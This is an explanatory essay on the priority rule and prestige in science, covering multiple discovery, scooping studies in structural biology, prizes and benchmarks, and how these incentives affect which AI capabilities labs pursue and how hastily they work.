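# How prestige and the race to be first shape which technical capabilities are pursued

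## What are priority and prestige, and how do researchers earn them?

Priority is recognition as the first person or team to make or publish a discovery. Prestige is a researcher's broader standing among peers and the public, which grows with each achievement that others recognise. Priority brings prestige through the priority rule, the norm that whoever discloses a discovery first gets all or most of the credit. When two or more teams work on the same result and each tries to disclose it first, they are in a priority race, and the winner is said to "scoop" the rest. This norm has existed in science since at least the seventeenth century, and it now extends to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers who expect credit for being first have reason to prefer problems that no one has solved yet and to work quickly.

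Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, collect examples of prestige from earlier writers: a law or model that bears the discoverer's name, a Nobel Prize, a seat in the Royal Society, a place in the history books, and everyday benefits such as a large office and the attention of graduate students. They use "credit" only for one scientist's act of connecting a name with a finding. Prestige follows once much of a field has made the same connection, usually without a committee or a specific moment of award.

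### Why the first gets the credit

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard explanation of priority disputes in a 1957 article, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. He asked why otherwise dignified and reserved people fought fiercely when someone else claimed a discovery of theirs, and he looked for the cause in the institution of science rather than in vanity. A scientist who publishes a result gives up control of it, since anyone may then use it. The only property she keeps is the acknowledgement that she found it, which her colleagues owe her. A rival who takes the credit therefore seems to be stealing, which explains the moral outrage in these disputes. An article on Merton's theory, *The reward system of science* (2017), describes recognition by peers as both what drives researchers' work and what they build their careers on.

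The most famous priority dispute was over the calculus. Isaac Newton worked out his version in the mid-1660s and published almost nothing about it for decades. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reached his own version in the mid-1670s and published in 1684. In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society found in favour of Newton, who was the Society's president and had secretly drafted much of the committee's report. Historians now hold that the two men made the discovery independently. Part of the trouble was that Newton claimed to have found the method first, while Leibniz claimed to have disclosed it first. The modern rule favours disclosure, largely because outsiders can check a publication date more easily than the date of unpublished work.

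Charles Darwin nearly lost priority for the theory of natural selection because he had held it for about twenty years without publishing. In June 1858, he received a manuscript with the same idea from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago. Within weeks, Darwin's friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker presented writings by both men together at the Linnean Society. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* about seventeen months after Wallace's manuscript arrived.

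Scientists were already competing to be first in the early nineteenth century. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, quotes followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon who complained in 1828 that fear of a competitor made scientists do in haste and isolation work that called for deliberation. Modern scientists sometimes attribute this rivalry to their own crowded age, as did reviewers of James Watson's memoir of the race to find the structure of DNA. Merton (1968), in *Behavior patterns of scientists*, called that idea a myth. His 1963 paper also observes that when a biography says its subject cared little for priority, it will probably describe a priority dispute within a few pages. For example, Harvey Cushing described the surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to priority, but a book that quotes this remark prints, some twenty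 pages later, a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated another man's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years. Merton picked these cases, so they show that the concern is old and reaches eminent people, but not how common it is. A survey he cites of leading American scientists is somewhat better evidence of that, since respondents named rivalry as a spur to their work more often than anything except personal curiosity.

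This arrangement benefits society by drawing effort towards new results and giving researchers a reason to share them quickly. In 2003 the philosopher Michael Strevens added a less obvious benefit, which Rubin and Schneider summarise. He described the priority rule as a scheme that rewards only achievement, never effort or talent, and counts only the first discovery as an achievement, so the runners-up get no credit. Under such a scheme, a scientist weighs a project's odds of success against the credit she can expect from it, and the expected credit falls as more competitors join. Some scientists therefore leave the most promising line of research for a less promising one with fewer rivals, and the field as a whole explores more possibilities. The winner-takes-all reward is a simplification. Where economists have measured the priority premium, the extra credit that the first team gets over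 the second, they have found that the second team still gets a good deal of credit.

Researchers earn credit for a result once it is ready to publish, so the incentive to disclose early also encourages them to keep quiet until then. Merton argued that the weight science places on originality leads to secrecy in the early stages of a project, violent disputes, and a steady flow of premature papers meant to stake a claim. He regarded these as normal responses to a badly integrated institution.

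### Multiple discovery

Priority disputes are common because two or more people or teams very often make the same discovery independently. These multiple discoveries may happen at nearly the same time, or years apart if the later discoverer did not know of the earlier work. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiple discoveries. Merton notes that the idea of multiple discovery is itself an example, since historians, engineers, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists each arrived at it independently over a century and a half.

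The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers have turned to the problem, whether because of a social need or developments within the science. Researchers far apart then make the same discovery independently. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) extended this explanation to all discoveries, hypothesizing that even those with a single known author are in principle multiples. On this view, a lone discoverer is often someone who published before others had finished, after which the others dropped the work.

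If that is right, a discovery that one team forgoes will be made by another. The inference is sound for known multiples, because the second discoverer did make the discovery. Extending it to every discovery is less certain, and Merton himself added a caution two years later. Historians can count the people who solved a problem but rarely know how many others worked on it and failed, so they do not know how many scientists, of what ability, a problem needs before someone is likely to solve it within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of teams they support to one or two, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

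He was arguing against funding agencies that wanted to eliminate duplicated research. In his view, duplicating work on basic problems is a form of insurance, partly against a discovery being overlooked. Some published findings go unnoticed until a later rediscovery brings them into use. A second or third independent announcement makes the field more likely to absorb a discovery.

Merton argued that others would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many lesser scientists to make them all. He rejected both the theory that great scientists are irreplaceable and the theory that they make no difference. His evidence was that scientists of undoubted genius repeatedly made discoveries that others also made independently.

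### Why being first is sometimes not enough

Under the priority rule, scientists mean to credit whoever made a discovery first, but whom they actually credit also depends on whose work they notice. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, who repeatedly said that well-known scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named the pattern after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. It appears mainly when scientists of unequal reputation write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. As a young man, one laureate in physics had watched a famous colleague get the credit for something the laureate had also worked out. By the time of the interview, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

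Merton relied on testimony and did not compare matched pieces of work. But he pointed out that his witnesses had gained from the pattern, which makes them more believable than people who had lost out. His explanation also seems plausible. Research of the time suggested that a chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and a familiar name is a quick way to choose among them. The effects build up, because recognition brings better facilities, which help with the next discovery.

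Rubin and Schneider describe cases in which the first discoverer did not get the credit, even though nobody misbehaved. James Sakoda published computer models of segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling published his in the same journal. Schelling's model is effectively a special case of one of Sakoda's, which grew out of dissertation work about twenty years earlier. Students still learn "the Schelling model", partly because Schelling later wrote a book that a much broader public could follow. Using a simple mathematical model, Rubin and Schneider find that uneven professional networks are enough to produce such outcomes. Every scientist in the model honestly credits whomever she believes was first, without bias, and the groups do not differ in skill, but prestige still collects around those who started out well connected.

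### How researchers earn credit in AI

AI researchers inherited these customs and sped them up. They usually claim a result by posting a preprint, a paper that has not yet been reviewed, on a public server. The server records the date, which settles priority for most purposes. Acceptance at one of the field's large annual conferences comes months later and signals quality. Researchers also earn credit through benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which developers score and rank AI systems. A first place is easy for anyone to understand, though it reveals little about the ideas behind the system. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and their result redirected much of the field.

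Companies also earn prestige through public demonstrations and product launches. Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in front of a worldwide audience in 2016. OpenAI gained more public standing from releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 than from any of its papers, although much of the underlying method had already been published, some of it by other laboratories.

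The shift matters because leading work has moved from universities into companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 percent a year earlier. At first the companies published much as universities do. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave test scores and withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

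Merton's exchange only partly holds for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems of their time. In his account, a scientist earned recognition by handing over the finding. A frontier lab can earn recognition by showing that its system does something new, without disclosing the method. Rivals still learn something valuable, that the feat is possible, and the announcement draws more of them to pursue it. Disputes over who did what, and when, also continue, as in 2026 over the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

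### Holding back

Restraint means choosing not to build, publish or release something one could. Responsible delay is temporary restraint during which the developer makes the work safer. Darwin's twenty-year delay would not qualify, because he was protecting his argument and his peace of mind rather than the public. But his fright in 1858 shows that anyone who delays, for whatever reason, risks losing credit when it goes to whoever discloses first.

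People who discuss restraint in AI often speak of "thresholds", a word with two easily confused meanings. A capability threshold is a level of technical ability that counts as an achievement for whoever reaches it first, such as the ability to solve a named problem. A safety threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires extra safeguards. One system can cross both at once. For example, if a model is the first to break into a well-defended computer network without human help, its developers earn credit for being first and may also have to restrict access to it.

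The most common argument against restraint rests on replaceability, the degree to which others would soon do what one abstains from doing. It applies the theory of multiple discovery to the choice of whether to wait. If a rival will get there anyway, the team that waits gives up the credit and prevents nothing. By Merton's conditions, the argument is strong when several well-funded teams already have the necessary knowledge and are working on the same problem. It is much weaker when only one or two groups can afford the attempt, or when nobody else has yet thought the problem worth attacking. A discovery is inevitable in Merton's sense whether rivals would make it within a month or in ten years, but in the second case holding back leaves ten years to prepare.

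## How does a reward for being first change what researchers do?

### The case for the priority rule

Strevens defends the priority rule on the grounds that it draws some scientists away from crowded lines of research. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had made a similar case in a 1990 article, *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagined a community of scientists looking for the structure of an important molecule, with a choice between a more promising method and a less promising one. If every scientist cared only about the truth and picked the method most likely to succeed, nobody would be working on the alternative if that method failed. Competition for credit can lead some of them to work on the alternative.

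Suppose ten scientists all use a method with a 60 percent chance of success, so each has a 6 percent chance of the prize. If one of them moves to a neglected method that gives a person working alone a 10 percent chance of success, her chance of the prize rises, even allowing for the possibility that a former colleague finishes first. The community also gains, because the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 60 to about 63 percent if the nine who stay still have a 59 percent chance and the two methods succeed or fail independently. Kitcher concluded that ambitious scientists may divide up the work better than scientists who care only about the truth.

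Strevens added a reason for giving the runner-up nothing. Society gains a lot from learning the structure of a molecule and very little from learning it again, so crediting only the first discovery rewards scientists roughly in proportion to the benefit they bring. This argument depends on the second discovery being nearly worthless, which is doubtful. Merton thought that repetition made a discovery more likely to be noticed, and in experimental fields a second result also checks the first.

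Kitcher and Strevens mainly studied how scientists divide themselves among different ways of reaching a goal. The priority rule may also influence which goals scientists choose and how carefully they pursue them.

### Choosing a problem

In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) modelled how scientists choose their goals. Sometimes a field faces a problem that everyone considers important, such as finding the cause of AIDS in the 1980s. Each scientist must then choose between continuing her ordinary research and joining the race. To join, she must spend a fixed amount F on learning the techniques and equipping a laboratory, and she gives up the credit she would have earned from her ordinary work.

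Scientists in the model differ in what the paper calls scientific capital, which covers everything that makes success more likely: ability, money, staff and connections. Breakthroughs come at random, so a scientist's chance of being first equals her share of all the scientific capital in the race. Write h for her capital, H for the total, V for the winner's prize, d for the difficulty of the problem, and x for the value of the ordinary research that one unit of capital produces in one unit of time. Her expected payoff from joining is then

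(V − xd) × h/H − F

and she joins if this is above zero.

Bergstrom and colleagues describe three linguists who could try to decode symbols from a cave. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. The prize is 20, minus a total of 5 for lost ordinary research, and the entry cost is 4. If Alice and Bob race, Bob expects to gain 15 × 5/15 − 4, which is 1. Carol would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. A race between Alice and Carol would also be stable, since Bob would expect to lose slightly by joining. But the scientists with the most capital always race, and the rest stay out, in the outcome that is safest against mistakes, which Bergstrom and colleagues consider the most likely. A high entry cost can therefore keep a race small even when the prize is famous.

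Whether too many people join depends on what the answer is worth to everyone else. When Bob joins Alice, the expected wait for a solution falls from half a unit of time to a third. If the unit is a year, society gets the answer two months sooner on average and pays Bob's entry cost of 4. Leaving aside any discount for delay, this is worthwhile only if the solution is worth more than 24 a year. Bob has no reason to make this calculation, because he joins for a one-in-three chance at a prize that Alice would otherwise win for certain.

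Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that a race can attract too many scientists when they mostly take credit from one another, and too few when solving a problem would benefit the public more than scientists' reputations. Economists who study competing firms have put more weight on crowding and other ways competition misdirects research. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani argued in 2021 that competition draws too many resources into the areas with the highest returns. Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus argued in 2017 that firms race towards easy projects and neglect more valuable ones that take longer.

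These results are compatible with Kitcher's. Fear of competition does push scientists towards neglected work, but less than it should, because each newcomer to a crowded problem counts the chances of being first that they take from rivals as a gain, although the community gains nothing from the transfer.

Researchers also choose how much of a problem to solve before they publish. A scientist who has finished one stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and use her head start on the next stage. In the model, publishing at once is more attractive when the finished stage was valuable or easy, when her rivals are strong, and when she has little capital. Economists usually welcome early publication because it lets everyone start on the next stage.

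Bergstrom and colleagues give a counterexample in which two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, want to know how a bacterium of songbirds came to infect ducks and geese. They must first sequence the bacterium's genome, which carries a prize of 60, and then work out the biochemical mechanism, which carries a prize of 30 and costs more to begin. If they can publish the sequencing separately, both compete for it. Elton, who has less capital, then drops out, and Daniela finishes alone. If only the full answer earned credit, both would stay to the end. Society would be about 8 percent better off in this example, because the answer would arrive sooner on average. The numbers are invented, and the paper has no data on real scientists. The example does show that credit for the first publishable piece can leave a less glamorous but necessary piece with too few people working on it.

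### How much more credit the winner gets

In the simplest versions of these models, the winner takes everything. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested that assumption on real races in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They chose this field because rival teams clearly work on the same problem, and the losers leave a record even if they give up. A typical project has one right answer, the shape of a known protein.

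Hill and Stein compared dates in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures, and found 1,611 priority races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. Researchers must deposit a structure in the archive before publishing it, and the archive keeps it secret until the paper appears, or for a year if no paper does. If a second team deposits a structure of the same protein during that time, it must have done its work without seeing the first team's structure, so the two teams were in a race.

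In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, tried to determine the structure of a complex of two proteins, one of them an enzyme involved in clearing toxins. Leiden collected its data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The structures were nearly identical, but Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's 39.

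Hill and Stein found that scooped papers received on average 21 percent fewer citations than winning papers, or about 44 percent of the pair's combined citations. Scooped teams were also nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals. This explains most of the citation gap, which shrinks to 4 percent when comparing papers within the same journal. Editors and reviewers therefore seem to create much of the reward for being first when they choose which papers leading journals accept.

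Scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, with a larger drop for novices (34 percent) than for veterans (16 percent). Five years after being scooped, scientists were about 6 percent less likely to be depositing structures.

Nobody assigned winners and losers at random, so these gaps could exist partly because better teams win more often. Hill and Stein found that a team's experience and the rank of its university did little to predict who would win, and they adjusted for such differences. This is fairly convincing evidence that finishing first caused the gap between two papers on the same protein. The career effects are less certain, because a small unrecorded difference in ability could keep affecting a scientist's work for years.

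Little-known laboratories also get less credit for winning these races. A well-known laboratory that scooped a little-known one received 65 percent of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that scooped a well-known one received only 46 percent, less than the team it had beaten. Merton had described this pattern, the Matthew effect, from interviews, without a matched comparison like this one.

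Structural biologists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the penalty for it. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine that they had submitted a paper. On average, the biologists put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 percent, when the actual figure was about 3 percent. They thought a scooped paper had a 67 percent chance of being published, against an actual 85 percent, and would lose 59 percent of its citations, against an actual 21 percent. Their fear may come partly from memorable cases and partly from the secrecy of the field, where most researchers rarely circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. These overestimates matter because scientists decide how fast to work based on the penalty they expect.

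The 21 percent figure applies to teams that had finished their work when they were scooped. Teams that were still working could respond by broadening their papers. They often added further structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and built on the winner's result. They took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams scooped after depositing.

### How long to keep working

A scientist who keeps working can improve her result, but she also gives rivals more time to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, built a model of this choice and tested it on the same archive. Their scientist has already started a project and must decide how many months, m, to work on it before publishing. She chooses m to make the following product as large as possible:

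exp(−rm) × P × Q(m) × expected share of the credit

P is the project's potential, the value it would have if someone carried it out perfectly. Q(m) is quality, the fraction of that potential the researcher achieves in m months. It rises towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. The factor exp(−rm) discounts later rewards at rate r. Her expected share of the credit is πw + (1 − π)s, where w is the winner's share, s is the runner-up's share, and π is her chance of winning.

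That chance depends on a rival she cannot see. She knows only the probability g that a rival exists, and that the rival may have started up to Δ months before or after her. If there is no rival, she should stop when another month would improve the work by a smaller percentage than the discount rate takes away. With a possible rival, another month also reduces her chance of winning by g/(2Δ), and each lost chance of winning costs her the difference between w and s. When both scientists choose the best response to each other, Hill and Stein show that they stop when

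Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(w − s) / [Δ(2w − g(w − s))]

The left side is the percentage improvement from a little more work. The last term on the right is the percentage of her expected credit that she loses by waiting. It is zero if she has no rival or if the two teams share the credit equally.

Hill and Stein derive three propositions. The first is that scientists spend less time on a project, and do it less well, when a rival is more likely. The second is that projects with higher potential attract more rivals, because scientists invest more in getting started on them. In structural biology, this investment is the time and money spent growing a protein crystal by slow trial and error. The third, which follows from the other two, is that scientists finish the projects with the highest potential fastest and do them worst.

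Scientists hurry more on important problems because those problems attract competitors. A problem's importance, P, multiplies the whole product, so by itself it has no effect on the best time to stop. A scientist who was sure of having an important problem to herself would take as long over it as over a minor one.

Some invented figures show how much the division of credit can matter. Quality after m months of work is Q = 1 − exp(−m/6), so six months achieves 63 percent of the potential. The discount rate is 1 percent a month. A rival exists with probability 0.8 and may have started up to six months earlier or later. The table gives the best working time for four cases. The 56/44 split matches the citations that winners and losers received. The 71/29 split matches the expectations of the surveyed biologists, who thought the losing paper would lose 59 percent of its citations, leaving it 41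 for every 100 the winner gets.

| Division of credit (winner/runner-up) | Expected credit lost by waiting, per month | Working time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0% | 17.2 months | 0.94 |
| 56/44, as measured | 1.6% | 12.1 months | 0.87 |
| 71/29, as scientists expect | 5.2% | 7.9 months | 0.73 |
| Winner takes all | 11.1% | 5.2 months | 0.58 |

In this example, the measured premium shortens the work by about five months. The scientists' exaggerated fear of being scooped shortens it by another four months and lowers quality from 0.87 to 0.73. If the real biologists behave like the ones in the model, accurate information about past races would slow them down even if the rewards stayed the same. But citations are only part of credit, and the fear may be more reasonable for jobs and prizes, which are harder to share.

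The same figures show how much a scientist loses by being the only careful one. If she works the full 17.2 months while her potential rival keeps to the time in the table, her expected payoff falls by about 5 percent under the measured split, about 19 percent under the split that scientists expect, and about half if the winner takes everything. Working for 17.2 months is also best for society in this model, because society benefits equally whichever of the two finishes first. So the larger the priority premium, the more a scientist must give up to do what is best for everyone else.

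### Did scientists rush the most important proteins?

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after whoever first described it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". In most fields, nobody could test such a complaint, because there is no objective way to compare the quality of two papers. Structural biologists do have objective measures, and Hill and Stein combined three of them into an index: how detailed the data is, how well the proposed shape fits data held back for checking, and how many angles in the protein's chain are unrealistic. The archive calculates or verifies these figures itself, so researchers cannot exaggerate them.

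Potential was harder to measure, so Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite each structure from facts known before anyone had solved it, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from, and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explained only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but a scientist choosing a project has to guess from similar information. The main sample was 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein.

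They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. High-potential structures were about 60 percent more likely to be in a priority race, and researchers took over two months less to get from collecting the data to depositing the structure. The high-potential structures also scored about 0.7 standard deviations worse on the quality index, a large gap. The timing is less reliable than the quality scores because the archive does not record when researchers began trying to grow the crystal.

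Rushing is only one possible explanation for the quality gap. Careless researchers might be drawn to famous proteins, but when Hill and Stein compared structures by the same senior scientist, the gap was still about three-quarters as large. Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. But size is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so difficulty might explain more of the gap than this adjustment shows.

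They addressed that doubt by looking at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with mapping as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups had less reason to care about being first. Only 19 percent of their structures in the sample appeared in a paper, compared with 83 percent of other researchers' structures. If important proteins were simply harder to map, both kinds of team should have done worse on them to the same degree, but if racing was the cause, the decline should have been larger among the teams that competed for credit.

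On proteins of low potential, the two kinds of team produced structures of very similar quality. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but much faster among the researchers who competed for credit. Subtracting the decline in the structural-genomics groups leaves a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, a bit more than half of the full 0.7 gap between important and unimportant proteins. Hill and Stein attribute this remaining gap to competition. They consider the estimate cautious because structural-genomics groups publish some papers and may feel a little of the same pressure.

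Structural-genomics groups were faster overall than other researchers, since they often deposited a structure without writing a paper. But they took slightly longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while the other researchers took less time on the important ones. The gap in time between important and unimportant proteins differed by over four months between the two groups.

The archive recorded only how teams had behaved under uncontrolled conditions, so Hill and Stein also ran an experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and varied the description at random. Among the 309 who completed the survey, those who read that the work would probably appear in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent among those who read that it would appear in a middling journal.

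A second question varied how likely a rival was. Respondents who read that a rival was unlikely expected to spend 17 months finishing the project, and those who read that a rival was almost certain expected to spend 11. The threat of a rival also reduced the quality checks they planned, but only by 3.4 percent on average, and by 5 to 10 percent for the two most important checks, which were repeating the main experiment and running additional experiments. Oddly, the threat cut the expected time by a third but left almost all of the checks in place. Respondents may have expected to work longer hours, or they may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip a check. Because they were randomly assigned, the threat of a rival very likely caused the difference in their answers, though they might not behave as they said.

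### How far the results reach

Structural biology is unusual in ways that suit this research. Its scientists largely agree on which unsolved proteins matter, so many of them see the same opportunities. They also work in secret, so they fear until the end that a rival will finish first. Hill and Stein would expect similar results in other fields where researchers agree on what is important, finishing second carries a real penalty, and steady effort improves the work. A few more months may add nothing where quality depends on a sudden insight, and researchers who open up a new subject may have no rivals to fear.

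Hill and Stein gave the same survey experiment to researchers in nine other fields, including ecology, immunology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete responses. The threat of a rival shortened planned working time in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them. But the link between a project's importance and the expected number of rivals was clearly strongest in structural biology, so important work probably suffers less in other fields. Fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted completed the survey, and those who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to answer.

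The lower quality of a protein structure matters only if someone needs a better one. A rough structure is often enough to understand what a protein does. Drug designers need more detail, and about 35 percent of the structures from competing researchers were too coarse for this by one common standard. But racing also lets other scientists start using a rough structure earlier.

Later researchers recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, which Hill and Stein calculated by replacing each first structure with the best version that anyone eventually deposited. A better version took 3.1 years to appear on average, and the second team usually had to grow new crystals and collect new data, repeating nearly the whole project. If a careful structure takes a year and a rushed one takes six months, rushing first and then redoing the work carefully takes a year and a half, six months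 more than being careful the first time.

Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971. The range is wide because they had to guess which later deposits were repairs and what each one cost. The middle of the range is at least as much as the Human Genome Project cost, about $3 billion. They did not try to calculate how much effort and speed competition added, and they avoid saying that science should have less competition. A smaller priority premium would reduce the rushing, and some journals have tried to shrink the premium through scoop protection.

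Repair was possible because a poor protein structure does little harm before a better one replaces it. The mistakes in this research were inaccuracies, and neither study has data on accidents. Economic models of races between AI developers often give safety the role that quality has in Hill and Stein's model. The pressure to stop work early may well be similar, but a second team cannot undo the harm by redoing the work if the first has let a dangerous pathogen escape or published the files of a dangerous AI model for anyone to copy.

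## How do prizes, benchmarks and famous problems decide which capabilities are pursued?

Researchers in many fields, though not structural biology, have to guess which results their colleagues will admire. A prize, a benchmark or a famous problem removes much of the guesswork by showing everyone in advance which achievement would earn credit.

The process usually starts with a test that a community accepts. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems, and for much of the following century solving one was enough to establish a mathematician's reputation. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, has a more standardised test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its four parts: a task, such as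 recognising handwritten digits; a dataset, with separate examples for training and testing the program; a way of scoring the answers; and a public leaderboard.

A test makes success easy to recognise. Anyone can understand that somebody has solved one of Hilbert's problems, even though few people could follow the proof. Employers, funders and journalists can therefore give credit without judging the work, and ambitious researchers choose work that earns credit. This leaves them less time for capabilities that have no test. For example, a researcher who makes an AI system's decisions easier to understand must first persuade her colleagues that this matters, and then find a way to show that she has succeeded.

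This account is plausible but hard to check. Communities set up tests and prizes for subjects they already consider important, so a subject may grow after a prize for the same reasons it won the prize.

### Scientific prizes

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) is the largest attempt to deal with this problem. They collected data on 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that were not linked to a prize but had grown at the same pace for ten years, as measured by papers, citations, and the number and eminence of the scientists involved.

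The prizewinning topics began to grow faster than the matched topics in the year after the award. Ten years later, they were producing 40 percent more papers and attracting 37 percent more newcomers, nearly half of whom were just starting to publish. They also had 47 percent more highly cited scientists working on them.

Money explains little of this growth, at least in medicine. Jin and colleagues examined 2,853 topics that had grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Funding for these topics stayed flat after the prize, yet they still outgrew matched topics that also had grants. Whether the prize included money made some difference, but whether it honoured recent work mattered much more. This fits the idea that researchers treat a prize as a sign of where they can still earn recognition.

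Prize committees may also be good at spotting topics that are about to take off for reasons that the previous ten years of growth don't reveal. Jin and colleagues therefore report an association and don't claim that prizes cause growth. The association is also unreliable for any single topic, since about 60 percent of prizewinning topics outgrew the topics they were matched with, compared with roughly half expected by chance.

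Prizes seem to have the opposite effect on winners. The Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, goes every four years to two to four mathematicians aged about 40 or younger. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared medallists with contenders, who had won other major prizes and were highly cited while they were eligible but never received the medal. Some contenders missed out through bad luck. Oded Schramm, for example, was born three weeks too early to be eligible in 2002.

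The 47 medallists and 43 contenders published at about the same rate until the medal was decided. Afterwards, the winners' output fell by about 24 percent relative to the contenders'. Before the decision, only about 5 percent of the papers in both groups were in areas distant from the fields that had made the mathematicians' names. That share then rose to 25 percent for the medallists and 10 percent for the contenders. Borjas and Doran estimate that the time needed to learn a new field accounts for about half of the fall in output. One medallist, Stephen Smale, moved from topology to the simple oscillators that physicists study as students, and his work on them helped to found chaos theory.

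The contenders were also free to explore once they were too old for the medal, but they did so much less than the winners. The end of the contest therefore cannot fully explain why the winners explored, and their secure standing probably mattered too. If so, even brilliant mathematicians stay close to subjects in which they can expect recognition while they still need it. The medallists' later papers also received fewer citations, but this is weaker evidence of a decline because the data came from a limited set of journals and may miss influence outside mathematics.

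### How shared tests organised AI research

AI researchers adopted shared tests because programs built from hand-written rules had disappointed their funders by the mid-1980s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this history using interviews and archives. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Each team's program would transcribe recordings the team had never heard. The most accurate would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

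At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. It won easily the next year, against more teams. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had failed to change their minds. The contests spread to other areas of AI, and companies began to sponsor them. DARPA had offered money, and prestige gradually became a reward too. Over time, a leading score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the major machine-learning conferences.

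ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had the greatest influence. Its organisers ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, and the 2012 winner was the neural network from Toronto, known as AlexNet. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. According to Koch and Peterson, its design was almost the same as a network from 1989. The difference was its size, 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, which the team could manage by training it on graphics chips.

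Neural networks had fallen out of fashion by then, and many researchers looked down on them. The ImageNet benchmark gave neural networks a way to win credit even from these critics. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson suggests that without such benchmarks, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

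After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Go became the best-known board game that computers still played badly, and its fame attracted researchers. By 2015 both Google DeepMind and Facebook were working on it. In January 2016, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's researchers were getting close, shortly before DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had already beaten a professional player. Neither company could expect to earn much from selling a Go program, so they fairly clearly chose the problem for recognition and for what they could learn from it. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, and the ImageNet contest ended the same year. Repeating a milestone brings little recognition, so researchers soon look for another target.

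### Fewer methods

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks eventually narrowed the field. They estimated publication rates for different machine-learning methods from 1993 to 2018. Papers on neural networks multiplied after 2013, while the number on other methods stayed about level, so those methods' share of a fast-growing field shrank. They explain this partly by career incentives. If a researcher needs a record score to publish in the best places, her safest choice is to slightly improve the method that holds the record.

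Machine-learning papers used to include learning curves, graphs of how accurate a program became as it saw more examples. Readers expected them, so researchers had a reason to build programs that could learn from little data. Tables that compare only final accuracy have largely replaced the graphs, which makes it harder to earn credit for a program that needs a tenth of the data but scores slightly worse.

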